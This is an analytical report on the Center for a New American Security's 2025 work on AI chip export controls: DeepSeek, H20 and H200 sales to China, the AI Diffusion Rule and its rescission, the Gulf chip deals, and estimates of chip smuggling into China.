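# The Center for a New American Security on AI policy in 2025

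## CNAS, AI chips and competition with China after DeepSeek

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, DC, that works on defence and foreign policy. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who had both worked in the Pentagon under President Clinton, founded it in 2007, and Richard Fontaine is its chief executive. CNAS describes itself as independent and bipartisan. Its staff publish reports, brief officials and testify to Congress. *Investing in National Security*, a year-end note to supporters (Fontaine and Flournoy, 2025), lists AI and technology competition with China among the areas where that work deepened in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term.

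Most of the writing on AI came from two of the center's programs. Vivek Chilukuri directs the Technology and National Security Program, where Janet Egan is deputy director and Caleb Withers is a researcher. Emily Kilcrease directs the Energy, Economics and Security Program, which handles trade and sanctions, and Geoffrey Gertz is a senior fellow there. Paul Scharre, the center's executive vice president, is best known for his books on military AI. Some authors work mainly elsewhere. Tim Fist, an adjunct senior fellow whose main job is at the Institute for Progress, wrote the center's 2025 paper on chip smuggling with Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

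CNAS does not lobby or take institutional positions, and its publications reflect only their authors' views. The CNAS authors who wrote about selling chips to China in 2025 nevertheless took broadly similar positions.

Individuals, companies, foundations and governments fund CNAS. Donors must accept in writing that CNAS keeps control of the content, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* says CNAS will publish a yearly list of everyone who gives $250 or more. Companies can also join a partnership program for private briefings and access to the center's experts. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a profile built from tax filings, shows $12.2 million in grants to CNAS between 2019 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the most, about $3.5 million, all in 2023 and 2024. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New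 American Security* puts the center's revenue for 2024 alone at about $14.1 million.

That link matters a little for the chip debate. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) thank Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, for making their project possible. Also in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Moskovitz moved a stake in the AI company Anthropic, reportedly worth roughly $500 million, to his charity. Anthropic has publicly backed strict chip controls. These ties are relevant to weighing the arguments, but they don't show that a funder shaped any of them.

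### Chips and the controls on them

Compute is the processing power used to train AI models and to run them (inference). It comes from AI chips, specialised processors installed by the thousand in data centers. A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Because few firms can do either job, the US government has some chance of controlling who gets the chips.

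The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, which forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or require a licence to do so. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that passed two thresholds, one for raw processing power and one for how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its top chip at the time, the H100. The H800's connection to other chips was slow enough to stay under the second threshold, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which has far less raw processing power but plenty of fast memory. This makes it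 more useful for running models than for training them.

### What DeepSeek proved about the controls

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both came close to the best American models of the day. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3's final training run used 2,048 H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Many commentators concluded that U.S. export controls had failed, because a Chinese lab had caught up cheaply after two years of them.

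Grunewald and Fist replied that DeepSeek had bought its H800s legally, before the October 2023 rule, and that the H800 was only 10 to 30 percent weaker than the unrestricted chip. On this reading, V3 shows what a talented lab can do with nearly the best hardware, but is little evidence of what a lab could do without such hardware. They added that DeepSeek would have built better models with better chips.

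The claim about the H800 holds up. The chip was limited by its connections to other chips, and DeepSeek's engineers said they compensated by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. That is about 15 percent of the processor, within the range that Grunewald and Fist give. But the defence covers only the October 2023 rule, which came too late to affect DeepSeek's H800s, so V3 is no evidence against it. Critics are right that the first round of controls, in October 2022, failed, because its badly drafted thresholds let Nvidia sell China something close to an H100 for much of 2023.

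It is also unclear what other chips DeepSeek had. The company's own count of 2,048 covers one training run, and Grunewald and Fist themselves estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If some of those went to DeepSeek, it got its chips through weak enforcement as well as legal purchases.

The claim that better chips would have meant better models is a counterfactual, and the evidence for it in early 2025 was thin. It rested mainly on a 2024 remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that access to chips was the company's biggest impediment. He may well have meant it, but blaming chips was also more comfortable than admitting that the company lacked ideas. Later events gave the claim more support. According to *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, a December 2025 opinion article in The New York Times,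 DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed that summer to train a new system on Chinese chips. When the company released its next model, it acknowledged that the system lagged behind American ones and named limited computing power as the key reason.

DeepSeek's efficiency techniques would still work if chips were plentiful, and a lab that gets more out of each chip gains more from every additional one. Scarcity may still have helped by forcing its engineers to use chips efficiently, and with unlimited H100s they might have built something larger and less clever. The bigger problem with the claim that DeepSeek would have done better with more chips is that it is hard to disprove, because its defenders can say of any strong Chinese model that it would have been stronger still. A fair test would keep the lab the same and change the chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Chinese hardware is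 the closest example, and it supports Grunewald and Fist's view.

All of this assumes that a lead of some months over China is worth a great deal. *Promethean Rivalry*, Bill Drexel's CNAS report of April 2025, discusses the stakes, which its subtitle calls "world-altering". The case for chip controls depends on stakes of roughly that size, because if AI were an ordinary commercial technology, giving up billions of dollars in sales to slow a rival by a few months would be a poor trade.

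### Selling chips to China, from the H20 to the H200

During that debate, the Trump administration repeatedly changed its policy on which chips China could buy openly. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20. Three months later, Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration quietly reversed course and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

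In December, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October, Trump went much further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the export controls, whereas the H200 is a full-strength chip, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It is one generation behind Nvidia's best line, Blackwell.

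Supporters of these sales made two arguments. The first was that the sales bring in revenue for Nvidia and now for the Treasury too. The second was that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, or "addicted" to it, as administration officials put it. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a software platform that the company has refined over nearly two decades, and a lab whose code and engineers are used to CUDA will tend to buy Nvidia again. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off the supply pushes China to develop its own chips more effectively, which ultimately hurts American leadership. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) reports the administration's view that H200 sales would raise the market share of American chipmakers while preserving the US lead in hardware.

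Supporters and opponents of selling AI chips to China can cite the same numbers. Grunewald and Fist, using data from the research group Epoch AI, found that only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* gives a similar figure for a single year, with 100 of 103 Chinese models trained on American hardware. Supporters see customers who already depend on American chips, while opponents see hardware that China's AI industry runs on and Washington could withhold. The dispute cannot be settled with these counts because it is about what Chinese labs would do next under either policy.

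Egan and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, accepted that the revenue was worth having but proposed another way to get it. In RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), which CNAS carried on 15 August, they argued that Chinese customers should pay for remote access to chips owned by American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Chipmakers would earn money by selling chips to the cloud companies, which would earn further revenue by renting them out. The cloud companies could check who their customers were and cut them off if circumstances changed. Each renewal would also be a chance to bargain, whereas customers who own their chips buy again only every three to four years.

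The proposal deals well with the revenue argument. Its weakness is that a Chinese lab can rent a cluster for a few months and keep the model it trains, even if the provider later switches off the chips. The control is therefore most useful if the provider notices a problem during training, but checks on a customer's identity reveal little about what that customer is training.

US policy has since moved away from renting chips. In November 2026, Washington tightened its controls to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers abroad, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. The new rule treats rented compute as a loophole, whereas Egan and Heim saw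 it as a source of leverage. It does not directly reject their plan, though, because they had counted on American providers keeping physical possession of the chips, which not every foreign data center offers.

After the August deal, Egan challenged the dependence argument in Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. She compares an AI chip to a generator. A power company controls the supply month by month, but a generator's maker has no control once the customer has switched it on, and the customer can later replace it with a different one. As evidence, she points to American labs. Anthropic began on Nvidia chips and has since moved most of its computing to other hardware, including Amazon's Trainium and Google's own processors, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Chinese labs have a political reason to leave Nvidia that neither company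 had, and Egan notes that Huawei is already investing in ways to make CUDA work with other companies' chips.

The American examples only partly support her argument. Amazon and Google can have TSMC manufacture their designs, but US controls deny Huawei that option. A Chinese lab that stops relying on CUDA therefore still needs a good alternative chip, and DeepSeek's trouble in the summer of 2025 suggests that one suitable for training was still far off.

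Yet the objection does little to support selling. China's shortage of good chips makes it dependent whether or not Washington sells, and Beijing was already trying to end that dependence. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Chinese data center operators were told to source more than half of their semiconductors from domestic producers. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* follows a debate in authoritative Chinese media and policy commentary over whether to buy H200s for speed or refuse them for long-term autonomy. Selling the chips could not keep China dependent if Beijing was prepared to refuse them.

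### How many H200s

The effect of the December decision depended on how many chips were exported. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that month that millions of H200s could upend the AI race, while small, gradual shipments, each used as leverage, would have a much smaller effect. On 13 January 2026, BIS issued a rule that allowed case-by-case licences for the H200 and comparable chips, and capped exports of each chip to China at 50 percent of that chip's US sales.

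Three days later, in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Egan and James Sanders worked out how many chips the cap would allow. Using Epoch AI's estimates, they put Nvidia's H200 sales at about two million, with 85 percent going to American buyers. Half of those American sales is 850,000 chips. Adding the MI325X, from Nvidia's competitor AMD, brought the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, compared with an estimated 390,000 from Chinese factories in 2026.

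The comparison is uncertain because the figure for Chinese production is an average of two widely different estimates, one from the research firm SemiAnalysis and one from Bloomberg. Using the same conversion with each estimate alone, the cap ranges from about one and a half to about four times Chinese output. Even the low end is a large addition. Egan and Sanders also found that the total nearly matched OpenAI's entire computing stock at the end of 2025, and judged it enough to train models as good as the best American ones or better. Training such models would require gathering the chips in one place, but Washington later approved ten separate buyers.

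They were harder on the safeguards, which they called "almost entirely unenforceable":

- Exporters must certify that no military-linked or blacklisted user will get access. Inside China, though, one company can pass chips to another, and shell companies can hide the real buyer. Egan and Sanders cite the case of Sophgo, a firm that Huawei had likely used as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC.
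- Exporters must describe how their customers screen remote users. This relies on Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba to report on their own clients, even though Chinese law obliges them to assist the military and security services.
- Exporters must also certify that sales to China do not delay American orders. The H200 uses the same TSMC production lines as the better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had already described that capacity as "about three times short" of demand.

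The point about Alibaba fits with Egan's earlier case for renting. In both articles her main concern is who runs the data center, and she trusts an American operator to check its customers but would not trust a Chinese one to do so. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* reached a similar verdict on the rule, which its subtitle gives as "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement".

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the new policy collects the 25 percent payment as an import tariff. The chips travel from Taiwan to a testing laboratory in the United States, incur the tariff on arrival, and then go on to China. Egan and Sanders suggest that the testing requirement may serve as a workaround for the constitutional problem as well as a technical check.

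They conceded that if American compute keeps roughly tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the US lead will widen despite the H200 sales. They worried more about the precedent, because chipmakers would use it to push for Blackwell sales next and BIS could raise the cap at any time.

Beijing did more than the cap to limit the flow. Egan and Sanders had already noticed Chinese customs authorities telling agents that H200s could not enter the country. By November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of addiction, since the Chinese government turned away chips that its own companies wanted. The surge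 Egan and Sanders feared had not arrived either, for reasons that had little to do with American safeguards.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were still some months behind the strongest American models.

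## The AI Diffusion Rule, its rescission and the Gulf chip deals

The controls on China left open who else could buy American AI chips. In January 2025, about a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to settle this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and set out who was exempt and how many chips everyone else could have. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, so the Trump administration had to decide whether to enforce the rule or drop it.

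BIS was worried that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries that the earlier controls did not cover. It also wanted the large clusters that train the most advanced models to stay in places where theft or misuse was unlikely, but it accepted that foreign buyers needed plenty of chips to get the full benefit of AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the rule a compromise and traced it to 2023, when BIS extended its China controls to several other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

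### How the rule worked

BIS put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying almost freely. BIS kept its existing strict controls on China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the two Gulf states.

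The limits for this middle group were in "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives two of the limits in H100s in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, and the others convert the same way. Chips could reach a middle-group country by four main routes:

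| Route | Limit in the rule | In H100s | Counts against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million units per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million units per country, in total, for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| National approved operator | 633 million units per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
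| Universal approved operator | 7 percent of the company's worldwide AI compute in any one country, 25 percent outside the allied group altogether | Depends on the company | No |

The vast majority of chip orders were small enough not to need a licence, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Universal status was for data-center operators with headquarters in the United States or an allied country, such as Microsoft. One approval let them build almost anywhere, though American operators had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. National status was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set their limits to keep them about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Both kinds of operator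 had to meet security standards covering their chips, data, staff and suppliers. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these operators' chips did not count toward the host country's cap.

Under the rule, a Polish cloud company that wanted 20,000 H100s in 2025 could import 1,700 without a licence and would have to apply for the other 18,300. Those would use up about 289 million, or 37 percent, of the 790 million units Poland was allowed through the end of 2027, and BIS would normally approve them. A second order of the same size would fit under this cap, but a third would exceed it, and BIS planned to refuse licences once a country reached its cap. The Polish government could get the cap doubled by giving Washington security assurances, or the company could win approval as a national operator, which would allow it about 100,000 H100s in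 Poland by the end of 2025.

The country cap therefore mainly pushed large buyers to seek approval and accept the security standards, which BIS said was one of its purposes. The cap was also tighter than the figure of 50,000 chips suggests. It limited total processing power, so it allowed only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer, more powerful B200s.

The rule was also the first to control exports of model weights. This control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting such weights required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse outside the allied group. Companies from the United States or allied countries could still store weights in most of the world under security conditions, and anyone could still use the models through an app or a programming interface.

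BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, so each time a Chinese lab released a better open model, American companies could have exported more of their closed models freely. With Chinese open models only some months behind the best American models in late 2026, the control would now cover a fairly narrow range of the most capable closed models.

The control on weights also applied to cloud computing. Ordinary chip controls may miss a Chinese company that rents American chips in a country such as Malaysia. But the cloud provider hands over the weights when training ends, and under the rule that handover could need a licence even if all the training took place abroad. BIS told cloud providers to treat a training job of this size as a warning sign if the customer's parent company was outside the allied group.

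### The CNAS comment and the rule's critics

Egan discussed the rule within days of its release on a Lawfare podcast, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). On 29 April, while the Trump administration was still deciding what to do, she and her colleague Spencer Michaels sent BIS a formal comment, CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). They took four objectives from the rule and added the last one themselves:

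- Keep the focus on compute as the basis of the American lead.
- Stop chip smuggling to China.
- Prevent competitors from overtaking the United States, while letting small quantities of chips flow easily.
- Stop adversaries from training frontier models through the cloud.
- Develop and promote American AI abroad.

Egan and Michaels endorsed the rule's aims but had reservations about its design. They wrote that it could help preserve the American lead "despite its risks", that its complexity and broad reach had alarmed partners, and that any revision should match what the government could enforce. BIS expected only about 800 extra filings, but that understates the work, because officials would have had to vet operators, keep a running tally for each country, and check whether a company had less than 7 percent of its worldwide compute in a country such as India, relying mostly on the company's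 own figures.

Their most specific proposal was to keep "cap-like restrictions" on countries able to leapfrog the United States, meaning the UAE and Saudi Arabia. That would have dropped much of the rule, since few countries have the money and electricity to build the world's largest data centers. They also wanted to keep the protections on model weights because of their effect on cloud training. If the administration removed those protections, they proposed making exporters' licences conditional on identity checks for customers using frontier levels of compute. Identity checks are a weaker safeguard because they reveal little about the training, but only a few very large customers would need to be checked.

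Anthropic was much more supportive in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), submitted the same day. It called the rule essential to competing with China and asked the administration to preserve and strengthen it. The rule's limits on model weights would have applied to Anthropic, but the company had no chip sales to lose.

Companies that sold computing power abroad objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. Oracle, a cloud provider, said a better name would be the "Export Control Framework for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC". Egan's July 2025 report, *Global Compute and National Security*, quotes this line and also collects complaints from governments. Poland's deputy prime minister called the rule "incomprehensible", Israel convened an emergency panel, and the European Commission said that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity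 for the United States, not a security risk.

Think tanks made the case against the rule at more length, including Brookings in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) predicted that middle-group countries would slowly drift away from American control and build their own "functional, mid-tier" AI industry on open models, a field in which China publishes the most. He rejected the argument that the rule affected only a few countries, citing India, Indonesia, Singapore and Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026.

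The CNAS comment answers much of this. Limiting the caps to the Gulf would have removed Poland's and India's grievance, and promoting American AI abroad responds directly to the fear of drift. But the narrower caps would also have given up some protection against smuggling. A cap on Malaysia limits how many chips can be smuggled from there to China. Without one, preventing smuggling depends entirely on enforcement, which Egan and Michaels thought was inadequate.

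None of the five objectives addresses Harithas's point about open models. The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained on American chips, so a foreign developer could escape it by publishing the weights. Keeping the weight protections, as Egan and Michaels advised, would have kept the incentive to publish. It is hard to say how strong that incentive was. A company that has spent heavily on training has good commercial reasons not to publish its weights, but a government-backed lab might be willing to.

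The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that limits on diffusion would deprive American developers of usage data from around the world, which they need for their research. This argument fits the rule less well, because BIS had put no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces. An American company could still serve users in Jakarta, though perhaps from a more distant data center, and learn from their usage.

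### The rescission and the Gulf deals

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), mainly cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to a second tier. Egan and Michaels had also raised the damage to relations, and had proposed repairing the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the agency promised to formally repeal and replace it later.

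Egan and Michaels had warned that even short pauses in controls could "open the floodgates" to stockpiling and smuggling. The rescission was a smaller step than such a pause, because companies had never had to comply with the new limits and the 2022 and 2023 controls stayed in force. Exports to the Gulf still needed American approval, which gave the Trump administration something to bargain with.

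BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day, listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). In one, it warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could break US rules. The others covered the training of Chinese AI models on American chips and the signs that a buyer may be diverting chips. Guidance is not regulation, but an exporter who has received a warning can no longer claim not to have known. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* explains that such knowledge can create a new licence requirement. Part of the rule's protection against cloud training therefore survived, in a weaker form that depends on what a provider knows about its customer.

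Trump was in the Gulf that week, and in Abu Dhabi he announced a partnership that includes a five-gigawatt AI campus. The UAE would reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centers there. G42 would also have to build a matching facility in the United States for each one in the UAE. Saudi Arabia got a series of company deals. Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had just launched, secured agreements with Nvidia and AMD for 500 megawatts of computing capacity.

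The UAE figure is ten times as many chips in one year as the country cap would have allowed in three, but that comparison overstates the break with the rule, because approved American operators could have put large numbers of chips in the UAE under the 7 percent limit without counting against the cap. G42's share clearly departs from the rule. If its 100,000 chips a year are B200s, G42 would exceed the 2027 limit for a national operator within two years.

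In an interview later that month with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, Egan first asked whether the United States would keep the largest data centers, given that American construction was stalling for lack of electricity and permits while the Gulf monarchies could override their own laws overnight. In her July report, she cited an Institute for Progress estimate that training a single leading model could take five gigawatts by 2030, the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus.

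Her other worry was China, the largest trading partner of both countries. She thought inspections and location tracking could manage chip smuggling fairly well. She was more concerned about remote use through the cloud, because a Chinese firm could rent the chips through a shell company, and even American cloud providers had no legal duty to check their customers' identities in depth. Washington would now be relying on foreign companies to make those checks. She judged adequate safeguards "very difficult but not impossible", and said she was sympathetic to the case for exporting, since countries that build on American hardware are slow to switch.

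Georgia Adamson of CSIS, interviewed alongside her, had visited a data center in the UAE and described its security as robust in many ways. But Adamson was concerned that exported chips are very hard to get back. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, argued that security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could easily deal with diversion. Nobody outside the negotiations could test his claim in May, because the government had not published the terms.

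### From caps to negotiated deals

Egan published *Global Compute and National Security* at the end of July, after the rule had been rescinded and the Gulf deals had become American policy. She thought the rule had the right goals but an incomplete strategy, since it restricted other countries without offering them much. She argued that the United States should keep the most powerful compute at home or with its closest allies and supply everyone else with slightly less powerful compute, as China would once it could make enough chips. Open Philanthropy also funded this report.

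Egan picked out six countries for individual agreements:

- The UAE and Saudi Arabia, because they could overtake American compute. She wanted strong physical and cyber security, checks on cloud customers and measures against diversion, with the rescinded rule's security requirements as a baseline.
- India and Brazil, because they are large, ambitious and open to offers from elsewhere. Egan suggested joint work on medicines and farming, and controls on remote Chinese access to large clusters in Brazil.
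- Australia and Britain, as partners in frontier AI if American electricity runs short. Her precedent is Pine Gap, the secret American-Australian facility in the desert near Alice Springs.

She also wanted more money and staff for BIS, whose licensing workload had doubled in a decade and whose officials relied on computer systems from the early 2000s. Two federal lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, would help pay for American AI projects abroad. To reassure countries that feared American surveillance, she proposed technical methods that hide a customer's data even from the company running the data center.

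Much of this carries over from April, including the focus on compute, smuggling and cloud access. The big change is in how to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States. In April Egan and Michaels wanted to keep something like a cap on them. In July Egan instead recommended continuing the partnerships with safeguards, and she gave no figure for how much compute would be too much. Promotion, which had been an added fifth objective, became the main argument.

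That is partly realism, since asking for a cap weeks after the president had announced 500,000 chips a year would have achieved little. But the safeguards Egan lists mostly deal with theft, diversion and Chinese customers. Even a perfectly secure campus in Abu Dhabi could outgrow any in the United States unless Washington limited the number of chips or the United States built faster. Washington keeps some leverage if the chips arrive in yearly batches, and Egan is right that the UAE had no other source of comparable chips. But that leverage is useful only if officials know in advance when they would stop shipments.

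Her argument against broad restrictions also has a weakness. She warned that resentful allies might stop cooperating on controls against China, and named Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as the countries whose suppliers matter most. But all five were in the allied group, which had nearly unrestricted access to chips, so they had less reason to retaliate than other countries did. The rule may still have soured relations with the EU as a whole.

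### What replaced the rule

The Commerce Department had still not issued the promised replacement by 17 July 2025, when the Republican congressman Mark Alford urged it to do so quickly. Alford thought the old rule would have helped China, and he wanted a stable environment for American companies (Alford 2025). Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, agreed that the rule had been too complicated, but their letter called a replacement essential to keep most AI infrastructure in the United States and to impose strong security requirements on facilities abroad. Brookings' *AI diffusion and how (and whether) to regulate it* summarises a June briefing for congressional staff at which Egan and three lawyers agreed that Congress should give BIS more resources, whatever rules the bureau enforced.

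The Trump administration worked through separate measures: the Gulf agreements, the May guidance, an export program in its AI Action Plan, and new rules for China. Under the January 2026 cap, China could buy 850,000 H200s, each with the processing power of an H100. That is 17 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland under ordinary licences over three years.

Action on remote access to compute took the longest. Egan and Michaels had urged it in April 2025, but tighter controls on rented compute came only in November 2026, a year and a half after the rescission.

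## Chip smuggling, location verification and the Chip Security Act

After the Commerce Department rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, there were no caps on AI chip exports to countries such as Malaysia, so keeping the chips out of China depended on catching smugglers. In June, Grunewald and Fist argued that smuggling was already undermining the China controls and that BIS had too little money and information to stop it.

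CNAS's main case study of chip smuggling comes from The Information, a technology news site. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with a local website and email address, then rented space in a Malaysian data center so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips where they were supposed to be. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

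BIS had about $55 million in 2024 to enforce all its export controls, not just those on chips. One officer handled investigations, inspections and outreach for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases that year.

### The evidence of smuggling

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, and American law gives chip companies little reason to produce one, since an exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully. Grunewald and Fist therefore relied on four lines of indirect evidence:

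- **China's record.** Chinese traders have long moved American technology past export controls. Shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions.
- **The incentive.** The best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best one that American companies could legally sell to China, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese chip.
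- **Press reports.** Six news outlets had found large-scale smuggling. Apart from the Malaysian case, one smuggler arranged an order worth $103 million, and police in Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Some sellers said they relabeled shipments as tea or toys.
- **Online listings.** A search of Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao turned up 132 Chinese listings for banned chips, 57 of them for servers and 75 for individual cards.

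China's record and the incentive explain why people would smuggle chips, but they don't show how many were smuggled. The press reports are the best evidence because reporters spoke to sellers and saw procurement documents.

The listings show that a market exists but are a poor guide to its size. Grunewald and Fist say they imply a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Only some sellers on Baidu Tieba said how many chips they had, averaging about 1,200 for server listings and 400 for card listings. Multiplying these averages by all 57 server listings and 75 card listings gives 98,400, so the total seems to assume that every seller on all three sites had as many chips as the few who gave a number. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and accept that some listings are probably fake. They also think the largest deals would never appear on a shopping site, which would make the true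 figure higher.

Singapore's 18 percent share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, which they cite in support, is weak evidence of smuggling. They note that this is far more than the region's AI companies could plausibly use. But according to Nvidia's annual report, 18 percent is the share billed to customers in Singapore, and less than 2 percent of revenue came from goods shipped there. Many multinational companies pay their invoices through Singapore.

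### How the estimate works

From this evidence, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That would be 1 to 40 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent. They put the share of compute for running models lower, at a median of 6 percent, partly because China could still legally buy the H20, which runs models well.

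The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results. The main smuggling route in the simulation runs through shell companies that buy fairly small batches from resellers. The two inputs for this route are the number of sellers in China, which ranges from 38 to 150 based on about 70 that The Wall Street Journal found advertising online, and the number of chips each seller moves per month, which ranges from 17 to 1,000.

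A simple sum shows roughly how these ranges produce the result. The geometric midpoint of a range is the number that is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. For the sellers this is about 75.5, and for monthly sales it is about 130. Multiplying the two, and then by 12 months, gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. This is only an illustration, not the simulation itself, but it also shows which input matters more:

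| Chips per seller per month | 38 sellers | 75.5 sellers | 150 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7,800 a year | 15,400 | 30,600 |
| 130 | 59,000 | 118,000 | 235,000 |
| 1,000 | 456,000 | 906,000 | 1.8 million |

The total rises about fourfold between the lowest and highest number of sellers, and almost sixtyfold between the lowest and highest monthly volume per seller. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much a typical smuggler sells, which is also what outsiders know least about.

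The low figure of 17 chips a month isn't an extreme case either, since it works out at about 200 a year, which Grunewald and Fist give as the average per seller in news reports. Their range goes far higher because some single orders ran to thousands of chips, and a few big sellers can account for most of a market. That is reasonable, but it means the median depends on a judgement about sales that reporters mostly did not see. The number of sellers is uncertain too, since the Journal could verify only 25 of its 70.

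Grunewald and Fist also modeled a route in which smugglers run real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, order chips directly from server makers and send some of them to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. A similar calculation gives about 63,000 diverted chips. They put the chance that smugglers used both routes at 20 percent, the chance that they used only shell companies at 75 percent, and the chance that the whole framework was wrong at 5 percent.

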